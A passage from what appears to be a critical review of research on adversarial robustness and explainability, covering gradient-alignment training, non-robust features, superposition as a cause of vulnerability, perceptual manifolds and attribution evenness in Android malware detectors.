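For the simpler targets, they chose a reference image rₖ for each label and set g(x, k) = rₖ − x, the change that would turn x into the reference. The reference was one arbitrary training image, the average image of the class, or the nearest neighbour from that class. A more principled version took the targets from a diffusion model, whose estimates of how to make a picture more likely Srinivas and colleagues also used. For a noisy picture xₜ, Bayes' rule gives

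∇log p(k | xₜ) = ∇log p(xₜ | k) − ∇log p(xₜ),

so subtracting the generator's estimate without a label from its estimate with label k gives the gradient of an ideal classifier. Ganz and colleagues used this as the target for the clean image.

They tested with AutoAttack, which makes their results more reliable than those of Noack and colleagues. The figures are for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

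| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

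Aligning gradients made networks more robust than ordinary training did, without using adversarial examples. It was still less robust than adversarial training when the attack used the same norm as training, except in two settings. On STL-10, which has 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets gave 66.0% accuracy under ℓ2 attack, compared with about 46% for adversarial training. Even with so little data, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 82.6% to about 55%. For a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the diffusion targets gave 61.0% accuracy under ℓ2 attack and 85.8% on clean images, compared with 80.5% on clean images for ordinary training.

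The claim that aligned networks cope better with larger budgets holds for the ℓ2 norm but not for ℓ∞. When Ganz and colleagues doubled the ℓ2 budget, the diffusion targets gave 30.4%, against 25.3% for the better of the two adversarially trained networks. When they doubled the ℓ∞ budget, the diffusion targets gave 1.9%, against 8.0% for ℓ∞ adversarial training.

Alignment can also supplement adversarial training. Ganz and colleagues added their loss to TRADES, a variant that penalises the difference between predictions on clean and attacked images, and ℓ∞ robust accuracy rose from 43.5% to 45.8%. That baseline was low, since RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, lists the original TRADES network with the same architecture at about 53%. By 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* had reached 74% at this budget, with a much larger network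 and synthetic training images. The 24% from diffusion targets alone is therefore far from competitive as a defence, though it is interesting as an experiment.

The gains also probably do not come from the targets being meaningful to humans. A single reference image per class was enough for 46.6% accuracy under ℓ2 attack, although one arbitrary image of a frog is a poor guide to what people look for in frogs. The target rₖ − x is the gradient of −½‖x − rₖ‖². A network whose scores had exactly that form would assign each image to the closest reference image, and the boundary between any two classes would be flat, so these targets push the network towards a very smooth classifier.

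### Attributions in the training loss

Two methods from 2026 combine explanations with adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues call theirs explanation-guided adversarial training (EGAT). Its loss is

L_class + 0.5·L_adv + L_guide + L_mix.

The adversarial term L_adv penalises differences in predictions and Grad-CAM maps between a clean image and its PGD version. The guide term L_guide pulls the Grad-CAM map towards a greyscale copy of the image. The last term uses blends of images from the same class and rewards concise maps.

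Under ten-step PGD at ε = 0.02, EGAT's accuracy ranged from 42% to 98% across the eight photograph sets, compared with 4% to 39% for ordinary training. On clean images, EGAT was more accurate than ordinary training on five of the eight sets. Chen and colleagues also tested three other attacks, but they did not use AutoAttack or compare EGAT with plain PGD adversarial training.

The closest substitute is EGAT's own ablation, which removes the guide term and keeps the rest. Without the guide term, accuracy under attack was equal or higher on six of the eight sets, and the average rose from 56.5% to 58.1%. Removing the adversarial term, L_adv, instead reduced accuracy from 55.7% to 11.3% on one set and from 42.4% to 4.4% on another. EGAT's robustness therefore comes mainly from adversarial training. The ablation doesn't show how much the Grad-CAM part of L_adv contributes, because it was never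 removed separately from the rest of that term.

The guide term did not reliably improve the explanations either. Chen and colleagues measured how much the predicted probability drops when they remove the highlighted region, and how much of it remains when they keep only that region. The guide improved the first measure on four of the eight sets and the second on two. A greyscale copy is also a questionable target, because it is the same whatever the network has learned and gives a bright sky more weight than a dark animal. Human-drawn guides raised clean accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of photographs, in one case from 46.6% to 56.8%, but Chen and colleagues report no attacks on those networks.

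Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use LIME to find features that a network should not rely on. They flag a feature if its LIME score is high without support from a reference network, if its gradient is large, or if its score varies a lot between similar inputs. They then mask the flagged features and retrain with

L_task + α·L_adv + λ·L_reg,

where L_adv is the loss on fast-gradient-sign examples and L_reg is the average squared gradient on the flagged features. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 rose from 44.1% to 71.4%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it rose from 23.1% to 42.0%.

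These gains are hard to interpret. If ε is on the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale, it is about a third of the standard 8/255. The attack was probably mild, since the ordinary network kept 44%, while Noack and colleagues' ordinary network kept only 0.7% at 4/255. Wang and colleagues report neither AutoAttack results nor a comparison with plain adversarial training, so the contribution of LIME is unknown.

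Their theoretical guarantee doesn't fill the gap, because it gives a minimum size for a successful attack after removing the flagged features from the gradient, but an attacker can still change those features. For the linear model with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a score of 1.5, flagging the third feature because of its small weight gives a minimum ℓ∞ attack size of 1.5/3 = 0.5. An attacker who uses all three features needs only 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43.

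### Smoothness as a common cause

Smoothing a function can make it more robust and its gradient cleaner without either property causing the other. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found recognisable gradients in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by combining a network's predictions on many noisy copies. This shows that adversarial training is not necessary to produce such gradients.

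For a smoothed score, the connection is almost an identity. If e is Gaussian noise, then

∇ₓ E[f(x + e)] = E[∇ₓf(x + e)].

The left side is the plain saliency map of the smoothed score, and the right side is the SmoothGrad map of the original score. The averaging that reduces the effect of small perturbations also removes noise from the map. Gradient penalties may work in a similar way, and Noack and colleagues cite recognisable gradients in networks trained to limit how fast the output can change.

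Robustness depends on the direction of the gradient as well as its size. When Noack and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the pixels in their MNIST targets, the networks' gradients became smaller, but accuracy under ℓ∞ attack fell. At ε = 0.2, accuracy was 54.4% with every pixel shuffled, compared with 66.9% with intact targets and 9.3% after ordinary training. Shuffling also destroys the targets' spatial smoothness and the information they carry about the robust network, so the experiment cannot show that a direction helps because people find it meaningful.

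## Experiments on the cause of adversarial vulnerability

Smoothing a network can make it both more robust and easier to explain. Some researchers suspect a closer connection, in which a single property of ordinary networks makes them both easy to attack and hard to explain. Their candidates for this property are predictive patterns that people cannot see, overlap between the features a network stores, and the huge range of images that a network assigns to each class. To test these ideas, researchers change the training data, the width of a layer or the training method and then measure robustness, but such changes usually alter other things too.

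### Non-robust features

Training for accuracy rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people cannot see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many of these patterns hold on new data but are easily disrupted by small changes to the input, and that adversarial examples exploit them.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average of

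min { y·f(x + δ) : δ within the budget }

is also positive. A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. Suppose y·f(x) averages 0.3 and an attacker can always lower it by 0.5. The feature helps on clean images, but under attack its average is −0.2, so it points to the wrong label.

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the training images. For each training image, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until both images produced matching last-layer activations in an adversarially trained network. They gave the new image the training image's label. An ordinary network trained on the new images was fairly accurate on the original test set, both with and without an attack. When they used an ordinary network to build the images instead, the network trained on them had good accuracy without an attack but almost no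 robustness.

The same training procedure therefore produced a robust or a fragile network depending on the images. But the images came from a network that was already robust, and may have passed on what it had learned. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different architecture, so the images did not simply encode the old network's weights, although they could still have passed on what it had learned in a more general form.

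In the second, better-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and then gave it that class's label. To a person, every label in the resulting set is wrong. In one version, the wrong class was always the next one in the list, so perturbed cats were labeled "deer" and perturbed deer were labeled "dog".

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) trained a new network on adversarially perturbed images, each labeled with the class its perturbation targeted. Cat images were perturbed toward "deer" and labeled "deer", while deer images were perturbed toward "dog" and labeled "dog". The new network was then tested on clean images with the correct labels. If it had learned from what people see in the training images, it would call a clean deer a dog, but if it had learned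 from the perturbations, it would call it a deer. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 perturbation budget of 0.5, the new network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore contain information about the real classes that a second network can use.

In another version, they chose the wrong class at random. The accuracy in this version may come partly from faint traces of visible features that the attack adds, such as a little blue when it pushes a dog towards "plane". Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such robust features explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. This explanation is less plausible for the fixed version, because the visible content of each image consistently favours the wrong answer and faint traces would have to outweigh it.

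If a network relies on patterns that people cannot see, an explainability method that forces its saliency maps to look sensible hides part of what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network only if training changes the network itself.

### Perturbations that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network and almost no others. They minimise

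L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where f is the network under attack, t is the wrong label, y is the correct one, and the fᵢ are ten other networks trained in the same way. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, while the second keeps the other networks right. Nakkiran tested whether the perturbations fooled a newly trained network, then repeated the experiment with shifted labels.

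| CIFAR-10 attack | Success on f | Success on a new network | After training on the perturbed images: correct label | After training on the perturbed images: shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's perturbed images learned to associate the visible content with the shifted labels, and learned nothing useful from the perturbations. Some adversarial examples therefore come from faults in a particular network rather than from a pattern in the data.

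Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never ruled out other causes. Their argument holds if only some adversarial examples come from useful features, since fixing a network's faults would then not remove them all. They pointed out that the perturbations that failed to transfer were the ones networks could not learn from, as their account predicts. They also said that networks trained on the shifted set follow the hidden patterns more than the visible ones, but in Nakkiran's replication this was true only for the ℓ2 attack.

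Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile pattern to exploit. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained an 18-layer ResNet on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 then altered its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, and became fragile because it memorised the wrong labels.

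The original paper's definition of a non-robust feature is one of its weaker points. Nakkiran objects that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart, which matches it on all real images but changes sharply on inputs very close to them. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features, and finding one reveals nothing about the data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits some artificial cases, but a network trained on artificial patterns would not have classified clean images correctly. The experiment is better evidence than the definition because it shows that ordinary attacks contain usable information about the target class. It does not show how much of a network's vulnerability comes from that information.

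### Interference between stored features

Superposition offers an explanation based on how a network stores features rather than on which features the data contain. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles. Suppose each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and an activation aᵢ, so that a layer's activations are h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ. Reading off feature j gives

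vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ).

The first term is the feature itself. The sum is interference from all the other active features, each weighted by its overlap with vⱼ.

For example, a network might store evidence for three classes in two dimensions, with directions v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.71, −0.71). The correct answer is the class with the most evidence. For evidence of (0.5, 0.7, 0), the network's readings are 0.5 for class 1, 0.7 for class 2 and −0.14 for class 3, so it correctly chooses class 2. If an attacker raises the evidence for class 3 from 0 to 0.2, interference raises the reading for class 1 to 0.64 and lowers the reading for class 2 to 0.56. The network then chooses class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence.

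If there were three dimensions and the directions were at right angles, each reading would equal the evidence. An attacker could then change the network's answer only by changing which class has the most evidence, which would also change the correct answer.

The same overlap makes the network harder to interpret. The first unit in the example has an activation of a₁ + 0.71a₃, so inspecting it alone shows a mixture of two features. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once and the interference is small, but an attacker can activate many together. If 50 features each overlap with a target by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 moves the target's reading by 0.25.

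Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed this link between superposition and adversarial examples and tested it in small networks. Their networks compress a list of features x into fewer hidden units and then reconstruct it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

A network packs more features into the same hidden units when the features are sparser, meaning that each one is zero more often. Elhage and colleagues measured this packing by dividing the sum of the squared weights by the number of hidden units. This gives roughly the number of features per dimension, because a stored feature has a weight vector of length about 1 and an ignored feature has one of length about 0. They found that vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025) replicated the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* and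 found a correlation of about 0.99 between the two measures.

One objection to this evidence is that superposition may not be the cause, because a network with more features also gives an attacker more features to manipulate. The toy experiments cannot fully separate these explanations, since sparser data lead to both more superposition and more features.

Critics also object that multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by a constant raises the measure without changing which class the network predicts. This is a good reason not to use the measure on image classifiers, but defenders point out that the toy network can't be rescaled this way. It uses the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, so rescaling them would spoil the reconstruction. Elhage and colleagues also used a second measure, which does not depend on scale and broadly agrees with the first.

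Another objection to the superposition explanation is that, if narrow layers force more superposition, deep and narrow networks should be more vulnerable to adversarial attack than shallow and wide ones of the same size. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in 2022. Defenders reply that two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. Critics answer that a narrow layer must still carry more information per neuron than a wide one if both carry the same information about each image. The two sides disagree partly about whether superposition is a property of a single layer or of the whole network, and comparing network shapes does not settle this.

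The toy task also made superposition likely to turn out to be the cause, because it left few other possible weaknesses. A network with room for every feature could copy its input exactly, so an attacker who changed the input would only change the correct output, without causing an error.

### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Gorton and Lewis tried to establish cause by intervening in both directions. They trained 30 toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units, reducing the share of active features from 100% to 10%. They then attacked each network by adding a little noise and taking a single gradient step, with an ℓ2 budget of 10% of the average input length.

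Sparser features led to more superposition and more vulnerability, except that vulnerability dropped where networks stored features in opposite pairs, two to a dimension. Sparsity changes the inputs as well as the network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs alone should reduce vulnerability, not increase it, because fewer active features leave fewer ReLU units for an attack to pass through.

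They then reversed the experiment by training the same kinds of networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one, and only attacks on the ordinary network activated many overlapping features at once.

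This is stronger evidence than a correlation, since the data stayed the same and only the training changed. But adversarial training affects more than superposition. It may shrink the weights, which would lower the measured superposition even if the network stores the same features. The arrangement of features looked very similar before and after adversarial training, which is consistent with shrinking being part of the effect. Robust networks were also often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, and Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable than others.

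The true features of image networks are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 networks that had been trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Each autoencoder could use only 8, 16 or 32 dictionary features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since fewer overlapping features should be easier to separate, and they could think of no other change that would lower the error.

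A low reconstruction error for a robust network's activations is compatible with less superposition but doesn't demonstrate it. If the activations vary along fewer directions, a few dictionary features can reconstruct them well, however much the directions for different classes overlap. Robust networks are also less accurate on clean images and may store less information.

Attacked images also activated more dictionary features than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the fast gradient sign method. The increase under PGD is consistent with interference, but an autoencoder may also activate extra features on any input unlike its training data. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

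Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet-18, so their image experiments test only whether robustness affects superposition. Their evidence for the claim that superposition causes vulnerability comes from the toy networks.

### Predicting attacks from interference

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) ask whether the overlaps between features predict the attack itself, as they should if interference causes vulnerability.

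Their synthetic task is close to the three-class example. Each input contains evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most. A linear network compresses the evidence into m dimensions with a matrix Wₑ, then computes each class score z_c as w_c·h, where w_c is that class's direction. Proposition 1 gives the ℓ2 attack that most increases the score of class t relative to class s:

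δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

An input change δ shifts the hidden activations by Wₑδ, which changes the gap between the scores by (w_t − w_s)·Wₑδ. Because this change is linear in δ, the best ℓ2 attack follows the gradient.

In the three-class example, the best attack from class 2 to class 1 points along (1, −1, 1.41). It changes the evidence for class 3 the most, even though class 3 is neither the original class nor the target. An attack of length 0.1 gives evidence of (0.55, 0.65, 0.07) and readings of 0.6 for both class 1 and class 2, so a slightly longer attack flips the answer while class 2 still has more evidence. If v₃ were (0.71, 0.71) instead, evidence for class 3 would raise both readings equally, and the best attack would not change it. The amount of compression is the same in both cases, so vulnerability depends on the arrangement of the directions as well as their number.

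Stevinson and colleagues compared the predicted direction with the perturbations that PGD found. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions it was about 0. These figures are limited evidence that superposition is the cause, because in a linear network the two would agree without it. The predicted direction is the gradient of the gap between two scores, and PGD follows the gradient of a loss built from those scores. Perturbations from Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had a similarity of 0.55 to the predicted direction in the largest network.

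Removing the superposition is a better test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget. With fewer dimensions, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 fell quickly.

| Robust accuracy | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
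| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes makes the task harder, which could explain part of the decline within each row. Comparing across rows mostly removes this problem. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction at right angles to the others, and attacks between the other classes left that class's evidence unchanged. These results make a convincing case that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples in this task.

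The same framework offers an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation or reflection have the same overlaps and therefore the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues varied how similarly networks arranged their features by changing which features tended to occur together in the data. With independent features, networks trained from different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When all the features followed a common cyclic pattern, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. The experiment changed the arrangement only indirectly, through the data, but together with the proof for linear networks it is good evidence that shared geometry produces transfer in the toy setting.

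It also suggests how the superposition account might be compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues. Correlations in the data shape the arrangement of features, so a perturbation that exploits one network's arrangement can contain information that a second network trained on similar data can use. Gorton and Lewis explain the mislabelled-image experiment in much the same way. The accounts still differ on why a feature is fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues hold that a feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with.

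Stevinson and colleagues tested image classifiers by inserting a narrow layer of m dimensions before the final class scores of a vision transformer. They measured the first-order change each attack caused in every class score and compared it with the prediction w_c·(w_t − w_s). They excluded the original class s and the target class t because any successful attack must change those scores. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

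| Dimensions for 10 classes | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with the prediction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

As predicted, the correlation fell as the layer widened, and the same happened in a ResNet-50 and an MLP-Mixer. Even without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay had an effect similar to narrowing. It reduced the number of directions that explained 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

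The last column counts against the idea that superposition is the main cause. Widening the layer removed most of the overlap between classes but raised accuracy under attack by only about two percentage points. Relative to clean accuracy, the widest network did worse. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, because accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur rose from 50% to 77%. Their point is fair, but the figures also show that interference in this layer had little effect on whether attacks succeeded. The interference did predict which other class scores changed during an attack. Earlier layers may contain superposition that widening the last one doesn't remove, and nobody knows the true features there. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

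### Counting features after adversarial training

If superposition makes networks fragile, adversarial training should reduce it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) tested this in a range of image networks and found that adversarial training sometimes increases superposition.

They also use a sparse autoencoder, but they count features instead of measuring reconstruction error. For each dictionary feature, they add up its activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all features. This gives shares pᵢ that sum to 1. The effective number of features is

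F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ),

the exponential of the entropy. Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition. In toy networks where they could check it, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

Bereska and colleagues adversarially trained networks of different widths on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a harder set of clothing images) and CIFAR-10, varying the number of classes. With two classes, adversarial training raised the effective number of features by up to a factor of two, but with ten classes it often lowered the number, by up to 60%. Among single-layer networks on MNIST, those with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes.

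They describe two regimes: a network with spare capacity adds features when it becomes robust, and a network at the limit of its capacity loses some. Neither regime explains why some networks gained features under mild adversarial training and lost them under stronger training.

In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the effect depended on the layer. Early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. When Bereska and colleagues narrowed the network to a quarter of its width, the gains disappeared. These results appear to conflict with those of Gorton and Lewis, who found signs of less superposition in robust ResNet-18 networks.

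Much of the conflict may come from differences between the measures. Reconstruction error depends on how much of each activation a few dictionary features can capture, while the entropy count depends on how evenly the network uses its features across the dataset. A robust network could have a high effective number of features and a low reconstruction error if it used many different features overall but only a few, clearly separated ones on each image. The entropy count also leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

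Gorton and Lewis also used networks trained on a different task, ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, while CIFAR-10 has ten. A ResNet-18 has less spare capacity on ImageNet, so based on the two regimes we would expect a loss of features there, in agreement with Gorton and Lewis. This way of reconciling the studies is plausible but untested, because neither study applied the other's measure to its own networks.

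If the entropy count is a fair measure of superposition, the results rule out the idea that networks always become robust by reducing superposition. The measure depends on the size and training of the autoencoder, and Bereska and colleagues recommend it for comparisons rather than absolute counts. They make no claim about cause, because their experiments change robustness and observe the features, not the reverse. Having more features also does not necessarily mean more harmful interference, because the arrangement of the features matters too.

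Their finding also complicates the usual explanation for why robust networks have clearer visualisations. If fewer features made a network easier to understand, networks that gain features should become harder to understand. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the new features may be closer to human concepts than the ones they replace, but they did not measure interpretability.

### The images a network accepts

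In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9, which they call the perceptual manifold of that class. They sample it by starting from random noise and following the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability exceeds 0.9. This procedure is much like feature visualisation without a penalty.

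They then measure how many dimensions the samples span. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where the λⱼ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. For an ordinary network with 94.8% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy, the samples of a class spanned about 3,060 dimensions. Natural images of a class spanned about 10 by the same measure and about 20 by a second one, which uses distances between neighbouring samples. The gap was even larger on ImageNet, where the samples spanned more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. For CLIP, a network that matches images to text, the samples spanned more than 135,000 dimensions both for a description of a bedroom and for a string of gibberish.

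Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set this large comes close to every image, so a small change is enough to reach it. They support this with a toy model in which the set is a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared distance from a random point is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

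Even after this large drop, the set is farther away than an attacker can move the input, because an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a squared Euclidean distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The toy model therefore explains why higher dimension brings the set closer, but not why imperceptible changes are enough to reach it. In the real networks, the measured distance fell close to zero for the highest-dimensional sets, so these networks are more fragile than the toy model predicts.

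Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets that lay further from random images. Salvatore and colleagues take this as evidence that high dimension causes adversarial examples. They also argue that non-robust features are not the whole explanation, because robust networks compress the entire set rather than ignoring a few patterns.

The sampling method makes this correlation hard to interpret. The samples start as random noise, which spans nearly all 3,072 dimensions. When a network is so fragile that a tiny change to the noise produces a confident answer, the samples are still almost the original noise and span nearly as many dimensions. A robust network requires larger changes, which move the samples away from their random starting points. The measured dimension is therefore partly a measure of robustness, and some of the correlation comes from the sampling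 method.

The fixed threshold adds a further difference, since robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly, while ordinary ones often exceed 95%. A probability of 0.9 is therefore much more unusual for a robust network. The networks also differ in architecture, training data and training method. To show that dimension is a cause, researchers would have to reduce it directly and see whether robustness follows, and none of the 18 networks was trained with that aim.

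The comparison with human perception depends less on these problems. In the most robust networks, the samples still spanned about 250 dimensions on average, and most looked like noise. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced no recognisable samples for any class. At 71%, a few classes gave recognisable samples, including dogs, horses and deer, whose samples spanned 80 to 140 dimensions. Even a network that withstands most attacks within the usual perturbation budget therefore confidently classifies a vast number of images that people can't recognise.

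## Explanations as robustness measures and attack detectors

Explanations can be useful measuring tools even though researchers disagree about what causes adversarial vulnerability. A proper robustness test requires attacking a model on many inputs with several perturbation budgets, which is slow, while an attribution may need only one backward pass. Some researchers therefore use attributions to estimate a model's robustness without attacking it. Others use them while a model is running to flag inputs that an attacker may have altered. The evidence for estimating robustness this way comes from a narrow setting, and most of the evidence for detection comes from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector.

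### Evenness and robustness in malware detection

In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) studied detectors that use the features of Drebin, a popular malware detector. Drebin describes an app by more than a million yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. A linear detector adds up the weights of the features that are present, plus a constant, and flags the app if the total is at least zero.

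Removing features can easily break the malware, so the attacker only adds harmless ones, such as a permission that the app never uses. The budget ε is the number of features added.

Melis and colleagues measured how evenly an explanation spreads its attributions r over m features. Let F(k) be the share of the total magnitude held by the k largest attributions. Their two measures are

E₁ = 2/(m − 1) · (m − Σₖ F(k)) and E₂ = ‖r‖₁ / (m·‖r‖∞).

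E₁ and E₂ both equal 1 when all the attributions have the same magnitude. If one feature has all the attribution, E₁ is 0 and E₂ is 1/m. For the attributions (2, −1, 0.5) of the earlier linear model, F(k) is 0.57, 0.86 and 1 for k = 1, 2 and 3. E₁ is therefore 0.57, and E₂ is 3.5/6, or 0.58.

They measured robustness by attacking each app with a range of budgets and averaging exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is the detector's loss on the attacked app. This average is close to 1 if the detector still confidently flags the malware, and approaches 0 as the attacks succeed.

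The study compared five detectors: a linear support vector machine (SVM), logistic regression, ridge regression, a linear SVM that limits the size of every weight (Sec-SVM), and an SVM with a nonlinear kernel. None is a neural network. The apps came from two collections. One, also called Drebin, has 5,615 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012, and the other, Tesseract, has 12,735 from 2014 to 2016. Each also has more than 116,000 harmless apps. For each detector, the table gives the correlation between E₁ and robustness across malicious apps.

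| Detector | Integrated gradients, Drebin | Integrated gradients, Tesseract | Plain gradient, Drebin | Plain gradient, Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Nonlinear SVM | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.04 | −0.78 |

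Gradient × input gives the same results as integrated gradients for the four linear detectors, because the baseline is an app with no features. Evenness correlated well with robustness on the older apps but less well on the newer ones. Melis and colleagues describe all the Tesseract correlations for these two methods as significant at the 0.01 level, but their table shows a weaker result for ridge regression.

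The plain gradient failed in the linear detectors because it is the same for every app, so its evenness never varies and cannot correlate with how easy an app is to disguise. Evenness could still help to compare detectors, and Sec-SVM limits its weights to keep them even. The attacker had to add more than 20 features on average to fool Sec-SVM, which detected slightly less malware than the other detectors when there was no attack. Only the nonlinear SVM provides a real test of the plain gradient, and there the correlation was near zero on one collection and strongly negative on the other.

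A developer who wants to choose the most robust detector needs evenness to predict robustness across detectors as well as across apps. Melis and colleagues compared average evenness with the average detection rate when the attacker adds 1 to 50 features, and again found mostly significant correlations for gradient × input and integrated gradients. But they compared only five algorithms, all trained on the same features, which is little evidence for a general rule. The scores also don't have a common scale. The nonlinear SVM had an E₂ of 0.26 on one malicious app and Sec-SVM had 0.66 on another, but the attacker had to add 31 features in both cases.

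### Sparse attacks and dense attacks

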